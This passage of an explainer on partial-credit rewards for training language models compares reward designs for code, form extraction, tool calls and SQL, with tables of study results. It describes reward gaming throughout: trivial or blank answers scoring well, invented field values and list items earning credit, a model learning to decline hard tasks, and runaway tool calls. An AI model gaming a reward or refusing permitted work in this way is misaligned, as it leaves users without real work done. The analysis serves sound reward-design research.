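| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, three of the four differences are negligible and the fourth favors the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts, the test fraction scores about two points lower in every pair. The size of the loss is uncertain because two points is only eight problems and the table has one figure per setting, but there is no sign of a gain.

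The test fraction sped up early training under GRPO. The speedup was much smaller under RLOO, and Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division had amplified the partial credit. A model trained with the test fraction for the first third of training and the all-or-nothing reward afterward scored 40.6 percent with one attempt, the same as a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

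A lack of signal doesn't explain the lack of benefit, since 77.5 percent of the groups with unequal rewards contained at least three different scores. To test whether the signal moved the model towards correct programs, Li, Liu and colleagues took 392 problems on which every rollout had failed and for which they had a correct program from a stronger model. After one small update based on the test fractions, the probability of the correct program had hardly changed.

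DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that took the wrong approach, such as using an unsuitable algorithm. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these, the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. One brute-force program passed 84 percent of its tests before running out of time, while a program with a better method but a logical error passed fewer.

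The test fraction has some value as a ranking, since it avoided this reversal in 202 of the 318 cases. But one misplaced program can undo much of the benefit of a well-placed one. In 225 of the 392 groups, some program on the wrong track had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The update experiment doesn't depend on the labels and supports the same conclusion.

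Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the plain test fraction did worse than the all-or-nothing reward on Codeforces problems with Qwen3-8B. They report gains of up to 8.83 points for a corrected version that reweights the tests, but it also adds a separate reward for passing every test and omits the division by the spread, so the new weights may not explain the gain. Li, Liu and colleagues gave harder tests more weight in a simpler way, without the other changes, and got 40.4 percent accuracy, slightly below the all-or-nothing result.

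### Data extraction: a form with gaps

In data extraction, a model reads a document and fills in a form, usually in JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. A program can't read the fields if the JSON is broken, so most rewards give no credit unless the output passes a format check. In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), an output scores 0 if it isn't valid JSON, lacks the main list of document elements or breaks off before the end. Outputs that pass get graded credit for their content and layout. *SO-Bench* (2025) uses a softer penalty, multiplying the field score by 0.8 if the output violates the required structure.

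When the structure is complicated, a strict gate can recreate the all-wrong group problem. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a plain valid-or-invalid reward as too sparse and grades the structure itself in finer steps.

For outputs that pass the gate, the simplest score is the share of fields with the right value. Precision and recall work as they do for rows, with precision counted over the fields the model filled in. Suppose an invoice has four fields: name, city, date and total. The model gets the first three right but can't find the total.

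| Output | Share correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share correct minus share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total left blank | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Total invented | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Everything blank | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken JSON | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the share of correct fields, a guess costs nothing, so the model should always make one. F1 makes a wrong guess cost something. In this example, guessing pays only if the guess is right more than 43 percent of the time. A trainer can also set the cost directly. If a correct field earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong value loses λ, a guess that is right with probability q pays when

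q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should be more than 50 percent sure of a value before filling in a field, and with λ = 3, more than 75 percent sure. The right value of λ depends on how the form will be used. For example, a clerk will notice a blank total and look it up, but may pay an invented one.

With a high penalty, however, a model that is usually wrong earns more by leaving the whole form blank. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post about extracting facts from military press releases, relays a similar case from Shopify, whose assistant learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

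Blank forms can also score well without any penalty. If 16 of 20 fields are blank in the reference, a scorer that counts matching blanks gives a blank form 0.80. Excluding fields that are blank in both forms removes this credit.

*Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) penalizes missing fields more than invented values, when it should do the reverse. Any output that lacks a required field scores 0, while an output with an invented value keeps its credit for the other fields. It would be safer to require the field's name but allow an empty value.

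Godoy also has to compare lists, such as the items on an invoice. Comparing them position by position would be a mistake, because one missing item at the top shifts all the others. His program instead finds the best pairing and computes

list score = 2 × total similarity of the pairs / (predicted items + reference items)

The similarity comes from a language model that places phrases with related meanings close together, and pairs with a similarity of 0.35 or less don't count. If the invoice lists a lamp, a desk and a chair, an output with only the lamp and the desk scores 4/5 = 0.80. Adding a sofa that wasn't on the invoice raises the number of predicted items to three. If "sofa" and "chair" have a similarity of 0.5, the score rises to 5/6 = 0.83, so the reward favors the output with the invented item. Exact matching would prevent this, but it would also reject harmless differences in wording.

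The reference can be wrong here too. In the press-release data, 197 of 4,822 entries spell the Afghan province Paktia as "Paktya". Adding a list of accepted spellings solves this problem and is much easier than repairing a faulty SQL query.

Godoy compared stages of training rather than different rewards. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of 0.507, and 79.9 percent of its outputs were valid JSON. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 0.573 and 89.0 percent. Dividing the score by the share of valid outputs gives an average of 0.63 per valid output before reinforcement learning and 0.64 after. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from more outputs passing the validity gate, and the graded field scores had little visible effect. *SO-Bench* also reports a large gain in valid structure and a small one in correct fields. These results give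 little reason to credit the field scores for the improvement, though they don't show that an all-or-nothing reward would have done as well.

### Tool calls: the name comes first

A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments, for example `refund(order_id=7, amount=20)`. It can have the wrong tool, the wrong argument names or the wrong values. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score each separately:

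- **Tool names:** the Jaccard similarity between the predicted and reference names.
- **Argument names:** the same ratio for the arguments, added up over the calls.
- **Argument values:** one point for each value that matches exactly.

They divide the total by its maximum and rescale the result to between −3 and 3. They give a separate point for the right format.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) objects that a call to the wrong tool can earn credit for its arguments. Its reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the set of argument names is also right, and the last 0.3 if all the values are right too. It is unclear whether the objection applies to ToolRL's reward. ToolRL's published formulas don't require the tool to be right, but *ToolSample* (2025) says that credit for argument names depends on the tool's name. The table shows both readings, without the format reward.

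| Predicted call | ToolRL, no condition | ToolRL, tool must match | MATCH | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(order_id=7, amount=20)` | +3.00 | +3.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| `refund(order_id=7, amount=200)` | +1.50 | +1.50 | 0.7 | 0 |
| `refund(order_id=7)` | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| `charge(order_id=7, amount=20)` | +1.50 | −3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The correct refund and the charge | +2.25 | +2.25 | 1.0 | 0 |

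Without the condition, charging the customer scores as much as refunding the wrong amount. The gate in MATCH fixes this, but MATCH doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model that refunds the customer and then charges her again gets full marks. ToolRL's reward at least deducts something for the extra tool name.

The next table lists the comparisons with an all-or-nothing reward. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and API-Bank is another set of tool-use tasks. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) used only the single-turn parts of BFCL, so its scores are much higher.

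| Source | Model | Partial credit for | Test | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Name, arguments, values | BFCL | 36.72 | 46.20 |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | The same | BFCL | 51.40 | 52.98 |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | The same | BFCL | 35.95 | 44.10 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | BFCL | 53.91 | 57.73 |
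| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | API-Bank | 60.47 | 64.32 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The same, gated | BFCL | 53.91 | 59.62 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The same, gated | API-Bank | 60.47 | 66.67 |
| *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* | Qwen2.5 7B | Format | BFCL, part | 84.82 | 83.74 |
| *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* | Qwen2.5 7B | Format, name | BFCL, part | 84.82 | 82.58 |

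Partial credit gave better results in the first seven rows and worse results in the last two. The version that did worse gave 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for the tool's name but nothing for individual arguments, so it is closer to a floor than to a graded score. That study also had about 70,000 training examples, compared with 4,000 in the other two, which may have reduced the benefit of partial credit.

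Some of the gains are less impressive when broken down. The smallest model in Qian and colleagues' experiment improved only from 76.4 to 78.0 percent on synthetic single calls. Much more of its overall gain came from recognizing when no available tool fits the request, where it rose from 12.2 to 56.4 percent. The Llama model did improve on the calls themselves, from 52.0 to 74.4 percent.

The all-or-nothing run of Liu, Yin and colleagues looks suspiciously weak. On API-Bank it finished below the untrained model, which scored 62.48 percent. They also compared the rewards using a schedule that picks questions near the model's current ability. With that schedule, the all-or-nothing reward reached 64.82 percent, ToolRL's reward 65.33 and the gated reward 72.19. But a reward that checked only the tool's name, and so scored a call with the wrong arguments the same as a correct one, reached 64.15.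 The all-or-nothing reward beat it by only 0.67 percentage points, so it can't have trained the model well.

The evidence for the gate is somewhat better. The gate beat ToolRL's reward on both tests, with and without the schedule, by between 1.9 and 6.9 points. The exact weights mattered less. Seven ways of dividing the credit among the tool name, argument names and argument values scored between 69.3 and 72.5 percent on API-Bank.

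*OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools. Its results support a different kind of gate, which rewards choosing the right tools only if the final judgment is correct. Training worked with this gate, but without it the model began to make far too many tool calls, much as TRUST-SQL's ungated schema reward led to endless exploration.

### When is partial credit safe?

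Three properties of a task explain much of this pattern.

| Task | Can the model fix one part without disturbing the rest? | Is a partial answer useful? | Can a trivial answer score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Usually | Often, if the gaps are visible | Only if blanks earn credit |
| Tool calls | Yes, once the tool is right | Rarely | Hardly, with a gate and a penalty for extra calls |
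| Code | Often not | Rarely | Yes, with easy tests or few possible outputs |
| SQL | Columns yes, rows often not | Depends on the question | Yes, unless precision counts |

If the model can fix the parts separately, credit for one part rewards progress toward the whole. For example, it can correct the total on an invoice without changing the name. But to get the brute-force program through its last tests, the model has to replace the algorithm that passed the others.

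The usefulness of a partly right answer determines how much harm follows if the model ends up giving such answers, though it doesn't make the rollout better training material. A form with three correct fields and one blank saves someone work, but a refund of 200 dollars instead of 20 is worse than no refund.

A high score for a trivial answer seems the most dangerous of the three, because training may then reinforce that answer instead of real attempts at the task. It is also the easiest to check for before training, by scoring constant programs, blank forms and calls to every tool.

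The experiments fit this account but don't prove it. The tool-call studies by Qian and colleagues and Liu, Yin and colleagues used four rollouts per question, while the code study used 16. At a success rate of 10 percent, 66 percent of groups of four contain no correct rollout, compared with 19 percent of groups of 16. The tool-call experiments therefore had more groups with no correct rollout, where partial credit can help, and this alone could explain why it helped there and not for code.

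SQL falls between data extraction and code, and where it falls depends on the question. A customer list without its city column is like a form with blank fields, since the reader can see what is missing and the model can add the column without changing the rest of the query. Missing rows are harder to notice. If someone asks for the shop's total sales and the query leaves out half the orders, the result is still a plausible number with no sign of the error. Partial credit is therefore easiest to defend for missing columns in a list, harder for missing rows, and hardest for missing rows behind a financial total.
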